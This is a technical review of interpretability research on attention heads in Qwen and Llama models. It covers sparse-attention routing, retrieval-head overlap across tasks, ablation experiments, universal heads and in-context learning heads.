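| Qwen3-4B, XAttention | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, XAttention | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
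| Llama-3.1-8B, XAttention | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

These shares set a minimum on how much the heads' routing frequencies change between tasks. In Qwen3-8B with a fixed window, 64% of heads are sparse on an average single-document question. The other 36% use full attention, so the heads' routing frequencies average 0.36. On code they average 0.22, so the heads' frequencies must differ between the two tasks by at least 0.14 on average. The same calculation for Llama gives at least 0.16 between multi-document questions and code.

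This means that in both models, about 40 key-value heads use full attention on a typical question-answering input but sparse attention on a typical code input. These heads make up at least 39% of the heads active on single-document questions in Qwen3-8B, and at least 43% of those active on multi-document questions in Llama. If some heads in Qwen3-8B never change, the others must vary more. For example, if half were completely fixed, the frequencies of the other half would have to differ by 0.28 on average between question answering and code.

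Qwen3 therefore doesn't use one fixed set of heads for every task, at least by the router rule. Tang and colleagues acknowledge in the main text that some heads in the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, switch between tasks. Their Qwen3 results are better described as a fixed core of heads that have full attention on every task, plus others that have it only on some. On code, only 22% of Qwen3-8B's heads have full attention on average, so its core can be at most about that large.

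The models could still differ in which heads they use, because the shares show only the net change. For example, two models with ten heads each could both have 70% of their heads sparse on questions and 80% on code. The first might use heads 1, 2 and 3 for questions and heads 1 and 2 for code, so two heads are active on both tasks. The second might use heads 1, 2 and 3 for questions but heads 4 and 5 for code, so no head is active on both. Llama 3.1 could be closer to the second model and Qwen3-8B closer to the first.

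With XAttention, the shares vary more in Llama than in Qwen3-8B, which fits the claim. But they vary slightly more in Qwen3-4B than in Llama, so this variation does not distinguish the two families. The accuracy gains over methods with a fixed assignment were also larger for Llama than for Qwen3-8B, which would be expected if switching mattered more for Llama, but those methods might also suit Llama less well for other reasons.

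### How much comes from the router

Tang and colleagues used the same targets for all three models, so the targets alone can't explain a difference between Qwen3 and Llama. Training could still have produced a difference by chance. Both of the imaginary ten-head models above meet the same targets, and the loss would be lower for one arrangement only if it gave better predictions. If several heads can do the same work, small random differences in training could determine which of them the router keeps active for each task.

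Tang and colleagues do not report training several routers on the same Llama model from different random starting points. If all of those routers switched the same heads on the same tasks, the pattern would probably come from Llama itself.

The router does learn to separate tasks. In the model's first layer, the pooled keys from three tasks were very similar before they passed through the task MLP and much less similar afterwards, so at least in that layer, much of the separation arose inside the router. Tang and colleagues argue that the router learned this without task labels. But the training objective used a different target for each group of tasks and separate weights for each type, so the router did have indirect information about which task was which.

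The targets also affect how much the heads switch. When Tang and colleagues lowered the target for question answering from 0.7 to 0.4, the shares of sparse heads differed slightly more across tasks. They used the same backbone, so a head's routing frequency can change without any change to the head.

How often the router gives a head full attention can also depend on the type of sparse attention available, because this frequency measures how useful full attention is to the head compared with a particular substitute. On single-document questions, 64% of Qwen3-8B's heads were sparse when the alternative was a fixed window, and 75% when it was XAttention. A head that uses information from the middle of the text loses it under a fixed window but may keep it under XAttention, so the router might give that head full attention only when the alternative is a fixed window.

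Some of the router's behaviour carries over to tasks outside its training categories. Tang and colleagues do not list synthetic tasks among the training task types, yet in Qwen3-8B and Llama the router treated them much like question answering, with 64% or 65% of heads sparse under a fixed window. This fits the pilot test, in which sparse attention badly hurt performance on synthetic tasks. The router may have learned something about which tasks need information from far back in the text, and not just the training categories.

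### Contradictory labels in the appendix

The main text and the appendix also differ on which tasks are sensitive to sparse attention. In the main text, Tang and colleagues describe question answering as sensitive and code as robust. In an appendix section on the training curves, they describe code and in-context learning as sensitive and question answering as robust. They say there that sparse shares of 0.80 to 0.85 for code and in-context learning mean more full attention, but by their own definition a higher share means less full attention.

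The main text is almost certainly right, because it matches the pilot test, the training targets and the final shares. The slides for *Elastic Attention* (2026) at ICML, a machine-learning conference, also list code completion as robust.

One slide also reverses the paper's coding of the router's output, which is 0 for full attention and 1 for sparse attention. These reversals are probably writing mistakes, not errors in the experiments. They still make the finding harder to rely on, because it depends on which cells of a map are red and which are blue, and there are no published frequencies to check the colours against.

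### One Llama model

Even if both heatmaps are accurate, they would show a difference between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not between the two model families. Tang and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models but only one Llama model. The two 8-billion-parameter models differ in training data, number of layers and much else, so comparing them can't show what causes the difference.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. RTPurbo's stable scores in two larger Qwen3 models support the claim that Qwen3 has a fixed core. But Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a Llama 2 model that were active on every needle test. Their tests covered only one task, used the copying rule and counted query heads, so the result does not contradict a finding about routing across six tasks in Llama 3.1, though it makes it less likely that the whole Llama family lacks consistently active heads.

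*Expert Heads* gives another reason for caution. It tested how Llama, Mistral and Qwen models identify relevant documents when the documents appear in different orders, and selected heads by how often they activated and how stable they were across those orders. A small group of heads consistently favoured the relevant documents wherever they appeared. The patterns differed by architecture, so Llama and Qwen may really differ. But the study varied the order of the documents, and heads that are stable across orders may still change from task to task.

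### Later versions and follow-up work

The conference slides for *Elastic Attention* describe the routing only in general terms. Some heads in the middle and higher layers always use full attention, others always use sparse attention, and some switch with the task. The slides don't repeat the contrast between Qwen3 and Llama. This omission suggests that the contrast was not one of the paper's main results, but slides leave out a lot, so it is not a retraction.

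*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from September 2026, describes the method in a similar way and contrasts it with two others, DuoAttention and HydraHead, which assign heads before the model runs. Because this contrast is between methods, it does not establish that one model family has more stable heads than another.

*Flux Attention* (2026), a follow-up from the same university, used the same three models but routed whole layers, rather than individual heads, to full or sparse attention. Routing individual heads had saved little time while the model generates its answer, because the parts of the graphics processor that finish the sparse heads early have to wait for the full-attention heads in the same layer.

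The new router also had different targets, 1.0 for tasks that need only the general sense of a text and 0.45 for retrieval tasks. It now switches all the heads in a layer together, so its choices can't be used to test the original claim about individual heads. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the head-by-head comparison of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

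## Do different retrieval tasks rely on the same heads?

The six LongBench categories that Tang and colleagues compared include tasks, such as code completion, that barely need distant parts of the text. A fairer test of a shared retrieval core compares tasks that all require the model to find something in its input. Some researchers have done this by scoring every head on each task and comparing the scores. Others ablate the heads that rank highest on one task and check whether the model can still do another. Both methods test whether the same heads are important, not how often they are active.

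### Comparing scores between tasks

*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) compares three tasks with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In MDQA, one paragraph among many contains the answer to a question. The MuSiQue questions in this study require three facts from different documents. In the citation task, the model receives ten documents and a statement, and has to give the numbers of the two documents that support it. This task comes from a summarization benchmark but requires no summarizing.

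Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 separately on each task, changing only the attention heads. They then scored every head with a version of the retrieval score that counts copied answer tokens. If $s_h$ and $s'_h$ are the scores of head $h$ on two tasks, the cosine similarity of the tasks is

$$\cos(s, s') = \frac{\sum_h s_h s'_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h s_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h (s'_h)^2}} .$$

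The similarity is 1 if the two sets of scores are proportional and 0 if no head scores above zero on both tasks. High-scoring heads influence it most. If each task had the same number of retrieval heads, all with equal scores, the similarity would be the share of each task's retrieval heads that the other task also uses.

| Tasks compared | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MDQA and MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.87 |
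| MDQA and citation | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MuSiQue and citation | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The two question-answering tasks rely on much the same heads, even though one needs a single fact and the other needs three. The heads used for citation overlap less with these, especially in Llama. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from the type of reasoning or the variety of tokens, since the answer to a citation question is always a document number. Training could also have contributed, because each task's scores come from a different fine-tuned model.

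For the citation task, the study also measured how often a head retrieved at least one token from the supporting passage. These scores had a similarity of 0.15 to 0.28 with the scores for the two question-answering tasks. Their similarity with the scores for copying document numbers was even lower, at 0.08 in Llama and 0.07 in Mistral, although both sets come from the citation task. The lowest similarities in the study therefore came from changing the definition of retrieval within a single task.

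Zhao and colleagues also built simplified versions of each task. In some, four-character codes replaced real names, or repeated sentences such as "The grass is green" replaced the surrounding text. Others contained no natural language, only dictionaries or lists to search. They trained a model on each version, and most versions had a similarity above 0.66 with the real task. The exceptions were a chain of dictionary look-ups based on MuSiQue and a list search based on citation. So mostly the same heads score highly even when the wording changes a lot, but not always when the natural language is removed.

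Two models can also use the same heads but perform differently. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on simple dictionary look-ups, it scored 0.48 out of 1 on the real MDQA task. They then replaced the activity of selected heads with activity from a model trained on real data. Replacing 71 heads that counted as retrieval heads in both models raised the score to 0.73. Replacing 71 heads that counted only in the model trained on real data lowered it to 0.43, and replacing 71 random heads gave 0.50. One explanation they offer is that training changed what earlier layers pass to the shared heads.

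The other patching results were less clear. The shared heads gave the best score of the three groups in 11 of 17 comparisons. On MuSiQue, they helped little or made the model worse.

### Ablating one task's heads and testing another

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues built eight fact-extraction tasks from American companies' annual regulatory filings. For each task, they ranked the heads of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then ablated the top heads from one task and measured accuracy on all eight. In every model, accuracy also fell broadly across the other tasks. Restoring the ablated heads' original outputs recovered much or nearly all of the probability lost on the right answer, while restoring low-ranked or random heads did not.

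The results carried over only partly from one model to another. Some tasks were easy to disrupt in several models, and the damage to a task in one model explained 18% to 59% of the variation in another. The damage caused by ablating a task's heads was less consistent, and its size in one model explained 2% to 15% of the variation in another. These estimates are rough because they rest on eight tasks. Separate training may explain some of the mismatch, since *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* found that heads in the middle layers vary considerably even between random initialisations.

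All eight tasks extract facts from the same kind of document, so it isn't surprising that they share heads. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested transfer between less similar tasks. They selected heads on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share few words. For example, the model may have to use a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to infer which character has been to France.

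They scored each head by how much its output from the needle favours the right answer, compared with its output from an equal length of other text. They then ablated the top 50 heads by replacing each head's query with an average one. In Qwen3-8B, this had the following effects:

| Test | No ablation | Top 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa (overlap with the right answer) | 0.401 | 0.000 |
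| MuSiQue (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| BABILong, which tracks objects through a story (accuracy) | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Ablating random heads had little effect on any of these tests. Without the selected heads, the model still recalled known facts and did simple arithmetic about as well as usual, so ablating them had not just impaired the model in general.

Transfer was less consistent in the other five models. Across all six models and both new benchmarks, ablation lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of twelve cases. The effect was most consistent in the three Qwen3 models, which fits the idea that Qwen3 has a shared retrieval core. The study included Gemma and OLMo models but no Llama model, so it can't show whether Qwen3 differs from Llama 3.1.

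Comparing selected heads with random ones can be unfair if the selected heads are concentrated in certain layers. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring*, many of the selected heads were in late layers, while the random heads came from the whole model. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, therefore ablates as many random heads in each layer as there are selected heads. If the model scores $t$ without the selected heads and $\bar r$ on average without the random ones, the effect of the selected heads is $\bar r - t$.

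The effect of an ablation can also transfer more strongly to similar tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examined models' tendency to favour words that have appeared in the context, even misleading ones. Ablating heads chosen for one type of relation between facts reduced this tendency for other types too, especially similar ones. Some heads may therefore serve all the tasks, while others serve only a group of related tasks.

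### Why similar scores and shared damage can come apart

Two tasks can have very different scores and still depend on the same heads. Take four invented heads and their retrieval scores on four tasks:

| Head | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Tasks 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of only 0.09 because head C dominates one and head D dominates the other. But if both tasks need heads A and B to supply information to C and D, ablating the top three heads from task 1 also makes the model fail task 2, because A and B are among those three.

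Tasks 3 and 4 have a similarity of 0.90 because head A scores highly on both. Suppose other heads can replace A, but task 3 requires head B and task 4 requires head C. Then ablating A and B, the top heads from task 3, leaves task 4 intact.

The number of ablated heads, like other thresholds, affects the result. If only the top head were ablated, tasks 1 and 2 would appear to depend on different heads.

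Even if ablating a head impairs two tasks, that doesn't show that the head performs the same operation in both. In *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don’t Transfer*, Quirke (2026) studied heads that met the usual criteria for having a particular role in three models. A computation depended on these heads, their activity encoded its result, and restoring them after ablation restored the behaviour. But patching their activity into a different prompt often failed to transfer the computation. Anand and colleagues' restoration results therefore show that the heads carry information about the answer, but not that they process it in the same way in every task.

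### Other definitions of a retrieval head

The score that Wu and colleagues introduced gives a head credit only for copying. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, replaced it with a score for attention from the question to the relevant passages:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} a^{(h)}_{i,j} ,$$

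where $q$ is the set of tokens in the question, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $a^{(h)}_{i,j}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives from token $i$ to token $j$. A head that puts 0.4 of its attention on the right passage scores 0.4, however that attention is spread within the passage. The model does not need to write anything, so the score can find heads that help to locate information without copying it.

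Zhang and colleagues selected such heads with 70 questions about chat histories. Masking the top 32 in Llama-3.1-8B made the model fail almost completely on the needle test. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, even though those heads had been identified with the needle test. Performance on the needle test therefore depended more on the heads selected with a different task and a different score.

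They also used the attention of 16 query-focused heads to rank passages by relevance. Heads selected using the chat questions also worked on CLIPPER, a set of claims to check against whole books. The top five passages included 97.0% of the relevant ones, compared with 95.4% for an existing method that uses the attention of all heads. The advantage is small, so this test is weak evidence that these particular heads are the ones that matter for CLIPPER.

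Heads selected on texts of 32,000 tokens also worked at 128,000 tokens. On chat histories, they retrieved 85.2% of the relevant passages, compared with 85.6% for heads selected at 128,000 tokens. On a combination of web questions and fact checking, their ranking score was 63.9, compared with 67.2 for the heads selected on the longer texts.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, measured attention while the model wrote its answer. They defined contextual heads as those that give the most attention to the relevant document, whichever of its words they attend to. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions, each with twenty documents, only one of them relevant, and changed how much attention the top 20 contextual heads paid to that document. Increasing this attention raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, while reducing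 it lowered accuracy to 32.0%, close to the 27.6% the model scored without the relevant document.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that contextual heads control the model's overall attention and have a different function from copying heads. However, they compared directing contextual heads towards the right document with directing random heads, not copying heads. Directing copying heads might also have improved the answers, especially since the researchers used labels to identify the relevant document.

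Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, looked for retrieval-transition heads, which retrieve information when the answer is in a different language from the text. For instance, they put an English needle in an English text and asked for the answer in German. A head got credit when its attention peaked on the English word corresponding to the German word the model was writing. They used another language model to match the English and German words.

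These heads also mattered when the whole task was in one language. Patel and colleagues masked 25 heads and tested the models on MMLU-ProX, a set of multiple-choice questions in several languages:

| Heads masked | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 36.6 |
| 25 random heads | 25.5 | 36.1 |
| 25 copying heads | 12.1 | 28.8 |
| 25 retrieval-transition heads | 8.6 | 17.9 |

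These averages hide differences between languages. In Chinese, masking copying heads hurt Llama more than masking retrieval-transition heads did.

### Does the task or the definition change the list?

The lists of top heads from these studies overlap far more than chance would predict, but much less than completely. The last column below is the number of shared heads to expect if both lists were random:

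| Heads compared | Model | Difference between the lists | Heads shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-focused, from separate samples | Llama-3.1-8B | Sample of questions | 51 to 53 of 64 | 4 |
| Copying and query-focused | Llama-3.1-8B | Task and definition | 32 of 64 | 4 |
| Copying and query-focused | Llama-3.1-8B | Task and definition | 8 of 32 | 1 |
| Copying and contextual | Llama-3.2-3B | Task and definition | 5 of 20 | 0.6 |
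| Copying and retrieval-transition | Qwen2.5-7B | Mainly the task | 25 to 30 of 50 | 3 |
| Copying and retrieval-transition | Qwen2.5-7B | Mainly the task | 0 to 6 of 15 | 0.3 |

Even with the same task and definition, a new sample of questions changed about a fifth of the list of heads, so any comparison between tasks should allow for this much variation. Overlap also depends on the length of the lists. Those for copying and query-focused heads share a quarter of their top 32 heads but half of their top 64.

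In three of the comparisons, both the task and the definition changed, so the overlap alone can't show which was responsible. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by choosing 16 heads in four ways and using each group to rank passages. The test sets were BEIR, a collection of search tasks, and LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about chat histories. Higher scores are better:

| Definition | Data used to choose the heads | BEIR, Llama-3.1-8B | LongMemEval, Llama-3.1-8B | BEIR, Qwen2.5-7B | LongMemEval, Qwen2.5-7B |
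|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused | Needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused | Web questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| Query-focused | Chat histories | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Switching to the query-focused definition while keeping the needle test improved the results by 1.9 to 9.0 points. Changing the data as well added only 0.3 to 3.5 points, so the definition seems to matter more than the task here. But these scores measure how useful the heads are for ranking, and two groups with few heads in common could be equally useful.

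The retrieval-transition heads are better evidence that the task itself has an effect. They are defined in almost the same way as copying heads, except that words are matched across languages. Only 67% of the matches agreed with human annotation in an English-to-Chinese check, but random errors would not explain why the top retrieval-transition heads in Qwen2.5-7B were mostly in the middle layers, while many of the top copying heads were in the last few. Finding a word to translate seems to involve partly different heads from finding a word to repeat.

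Changing the language can also change which heads qualify when the model only has to copy. Patel and colleagues ran the ordinary needle test in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. Of the heads that qualified in at least one language, 57.6% qualified in all five in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 41.5% in Phi-3.5, a smaller Microsoft model. Their cut-off was a score of 0.01, a tenth of the one Wu and colleagues used, so heads with very low scores could easily qualify in one language but not another.

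Heads were more stable in Qwen than in Llama, as Tang and colleagues also found. However, this result concerns which heads qualify across languages, while theirs concerns how often a router gives heads full attention across tasks. The Qwen model here is also from the generation before Qwen3. Patel and colleagues link the sharing to training data, because models trained on more non-English text tended to share more heads between languages.

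## Do tasks other than retrieval have heads of their own?

The tasks compared so far mostly required a model to find something in its input. Arithmetic, programming and rhyming depend much less on retrieval, so they may need different heads. Most studies of such tasks test which heads a model needs for each one, not how often a head is active.

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) removed heads one at a time from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model used mainly for classifying text. Heads that mattered on one dataset also tended to matter on a second. But for each model, both datasets tested the same task on different kinds of text, so the result doesn't show that different tasks share heads.

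### Finding the few heads that a task needs

Testing heads one at a time is slow in models with a thousand heads or more. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used a faster method. They ablated many random groups of heads and then worked out which heads had caused the losses. For the GSM8K mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure was:

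1. Switch off about 2% of the model's 1,024 heads, or roughly 20, chosen at random.
2. Measure accuracy on 100 problems.
3. Repeat this 100 times with different groups, so that each head is off in about two runs.
4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the heads that were off.

The regression, known as a Lasso, looks for the effects $x$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1 .$$

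Here $y$ lists the accuracy in each of the $M$ runs, $\Phi$ records which heads were off, and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. The entry $x_j$ is the change in accuracy from switching off head $j$. The second term penalises nonzero effects, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves only a few heads.

Suppose accuracy is about 75% in most runs but about 45% in the two runs with head 7 turned off. The other heads turned off in those two runs were different, so the regression attributes the drop to head 7. This method works only if few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

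The method did nearly as well as slower ones. In one comparison, disabling the five heads it found lowered the model's GSM8K score by 48.4 points. Repeatedly searching for the single most damaging head to disable produced a set that lowered the score by 55.4 points, but it took 5,120 runs instead of 100.

The table shows how many points each model lost without the five heads selected for a task. MBPP is a set of programming problems. The swearing score is the number of swear words the model produces as a percentage of its usual number.

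| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

The average score on four general tests never fell by more than 3.7 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MBPP. The selected heads therefore matter much more for their own task than for the general tests, but those tests all have fixed answer options, so damage to longer written answers might not show up. The swearing results are less certain because that test had only 12 prompts and the results varied widely between repetitions.

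The selected heads are not enough to perform the task on their own. When Bair and colleagues kept them and ablated most of the other heads, the model performed poorly.

### Do two mathematics tests share heads?

In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the five heads selected on GSM8K lowered the score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, and ablating the five selected on arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Two heads appear in both sets. Earlier work found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second, which plausibly explains the overlap.

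The smallest Llama model gave a different result. Disabling its GSM8K heads lowered its score by 22.8 points on GSM8K but only 2.0 on arithmetic, and the lists of heads for the two tasks do not overlap. The same two tasks can therefore appear to share heads in one model but not in another of the same family.

The lists of heads for different kinds of task hardly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lists for GSM8K, MBPP, swearing and rhyming have 20 entries in total, and only one head appears twice, on the swearing and rhyming lists.

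This is weaker evidence of separate heads than it looks, partly because the lists are noisy. For GSM8K, Bair and colleagues compared the five heads from 100 runs with the five most damaging heads in one-at-a-time ablation. On average, only a third matched. Two heads did most of the damage, and the remaining places went to heads whose effects were small and hard to rank. The same noise may explain why the lists for two tasks differ.

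The method can also miss heads that can replace each other. With 2% of heads turned off in each of 100 runs, both heads in a given pair are off in only 0.04 runs on average. If either head is enough on its own, the runs will almost never show that the model needs at least one of them. Two tasks could both rely on such a pair without either task's list including it.

Finally, Bair and colleagues removed one group of shared heads from the lists and studied it separately. They call these universal heads.

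### Universal heads

In this study, a universal head is one whose ablation damages performance on several tasks. These heads are different from the universally active heads discussed earlier. Bair and colleagues found universal heads in all three Llama models and in two of the three Qwen models. The table gives the change in score after ablating each universal head in Llama-3.1-8B on its own, and one from each of the other models that have them. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

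| Model | Layer and head | Mathematics | Programming | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 0, head 31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Layer 1, head 23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Layer 1, head 29 | −41.4 | −31.6 | −8.4 | −23.4 |
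| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 0, head 3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Layer 0, head 27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

Even these heads do not matter for every task. Without head 29 in layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B got almost no mathematics or programming problems right, but it could still rhyme and swear about as well as usual. Ablating head 31 in the same layer lowered the model's score by 47.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, but by only 0.2 points on the exam questions in MMLU.

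The two Qwen heads are even less universal. Ablating the one in Qwen2.5-14B hurt mathematics and programming but lowered the model's score on the general tests by only 1.9 points. That head counts as universal here because it is needed for two kinds of task, even though ablating the five heads listed as specific to programming in the same model lowered the general score slightly more, by 2.2 points.

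All ten heads in the three Llama models are in the first two layers, and in each layer they belong to the last group of query heads that share a key-value head. Meta made the two smaller models by pruning the 8B model, so the three models are not independent evidence of this pattern. The smaller ones probably inherited these heads.

Ablating universal heads also caused a different kind of failure. Without head 29 in layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K. On MBPP, it kept writing a function that checks for prime numbers, whatever the question. Bair and colleagues suggest that universal heads support basic functions needed to produce coherent text.

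Alternatively, some of these heads may add roughly the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on it. Setting a head's output to zero would then disrupt the model even if the head contributed nothing specific to the input. Replacing the output with its average would do much less damage. Bair and colleagues tried this with the mathematics heads, and the GSM8K score fell only slightly less than it did with zeroing (36.3 points instead of 40.6). They report no such test for universal heads, where it would be more informative.

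Tang and colleagues found no universally active heads in their routing heatmaps for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The two findings are compatible. Head 31 in layer 0, for example, attends mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. The fixed-window version of sparse attention keeps that token, so routing this head to full attention would bring little benefit, even if ablating the head causes a lot of damage.

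### Heads for a question format

The importance of some heads in the smaller Llama models seems to depend on how a question is presented. Bair and colleagues looked for heads that the models need on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating head 14 in layer 0 lowered the score by 41.1 points on the biology questions and 36.7 on MMLU, which has a very similar format, but by only 1.3 on GSM8K.

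The researchers suggest that the head may help the model use the multiple-choice format, whatever the subject. They found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B. If their explanation is right, tests on different subjects may share heads because their questions look alike, and the overlap would be weak evidence of shared knowledge or reasoning.

### Recognising a task and learning it

Researchers can use in-context learning to compare tasks that share a format, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative" after a few labelled examples. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) divide in-context learning into task recognition, which means working out which labels are possible, and task learning, which means choosing the right label for the new text.

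They score heads for each part separately, using the vectors that the model uses to turn its final state into a probability for each token. Let $a_h$ be what head $h$ adds to the residual stream at the last token, $w_y$ the vector for label $y$, and $y^*$ the correct label. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the label vectors, which keeps only the part of $a_h$ in that space. The scores are

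$$\text{recognition}(h) = \lVert P a_h \rVert, \qquad \text{learning}(h) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \ne y^*}\; a_h \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a_h \rVert}.$$

A head has a high recognition score if it adds a lot in the direction of the labels, correct or incorrect. It has a high learning score if what it adds there favours the correct label over the others.

In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Ablating the top 3% of learning heads reduced this share by only about 10 points but reduced accuracy by about 30, so the model still usually gave a valid label but more often gave the wrong one.

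Yang and colleagues then compared the top 3% of heads across all 21 pairs of seven classification datasets. They also included induction heads, which they identified by how much the last token attends to the labels in the examples. Recognition and induction heads overlapped more between datasets than learning heads did, and this was broadly true of all six models tested. They concluded that recognition and induction heads stay the same across tasks, while learning heads adapt to each dataset.

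### How much overlap would chance produce?

If a model has $N$ heads and two random lists each contain a fraction $p$ of them, the lists share about $p^2 N$ heads. Together they contain $2pN - p^2 N$ different heads, so the Jaccard similarity expected by chance is approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2 N}{2pN - p^2 N} = \frac{p}{2 - p}.$$

Two random lists that each contain 3% of a model's heads have a similarity of about 0.015 (0.03/1.97) by chance. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 30 heads, and the two share 0.88 of a head on average. The similarity expected by chance rises with the length of the lists, to 0.026 for the top 5%, 0.053 for the top 10% and 0.11 for the top 20%. A similarity of 0.1 is therefore high for the top 3% but slightly below chance for the top 20%.

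Yang and colleagues also measured overlap in a task with two parts. Given "Germany, quick", the model had to answer with the capital of the country and then the opposite of the adjective. They chose recognition and learning heads separately for each part:

| Comparison between the two parts | Recognition heads | Learning heads |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of the top heads | 0.342 | 0.186 |
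| Rank correlation across all heads | 0.84 | 0.30 |

If the lists were of equal length, about 51% of the recognition heads and 31% of the learning heads were on both lists. The paper describes these as the top 3%, but the overlap scores don't fit lists of 30 heads, where 15 shared heads would give 0.333 and 16 would give 0.364. They do fit lists of 51 or 102 heads, the top 5% or 10%. Chance overlap would then be 0.026 or 0.053, so even the learning heads overlapped much more than random lists would. Learning heads are more task-specific than recognition heads, but the two parts don't use entirely separate sets.

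### Are recognition heads really shared?

The recognition score gives an advantage to heads with large outputs because it measures the length of a head's output in the label space without dividing by the output's total length. In Llama-3-8B, where the output has 4,096 entries, a vector pointing in a random direction has about 2% of its length in the label space for a task with two labels. A head with a randomly directed output of length 10 would therefore score about 0.22, higher than the 0.20 for a head with an output of length 1 that has 20% of its length in the label space.

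A head that writes long vectors on every input could therefore rank highly on every dataset. The learning score does not have this bias, because doubling a head's output doubles both the numerator and the denominator. Some of the difference in overlap between recognition and learning heads may therefore come from how the heads are scored rather than from what they do.

The datasets are also quite similar. Two of the seven use the labels "positive" and "negative", two use "true", "maybe" and "false", and another uses "true" and "false", so four of the 21 pairs of datasets share at least two labels. All seven present labelled examples in much the same layout, so heads that attend to labels play a similar role in each. This could explain much of the overlap between induction heads, whose score depends on attention and not on the length of the output.

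Ablation provides more direct evidence that tasks share heads. Yang and colleagues chose recognition heads using one set of film reviews, then ablated them on the other six datasets. In the three Llama models, accuracy fell to nearly zero on three of the six datasets. One was another set of film reviews with the same labels, but the other two involved judging whether one sentence follows from another and used labels such as "true" and "false". Accuracy fell less on two more datasets, and the effect was generally weaker in the two Qwen models.

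The two-part task gave a similar result. Ablating the recognition heads for one part damaged the other part too, while ablating the learning heads for one part had little effect on the other part. Capital cities and adjectives are very different sets of labels, so shared label words cannot explain this result.

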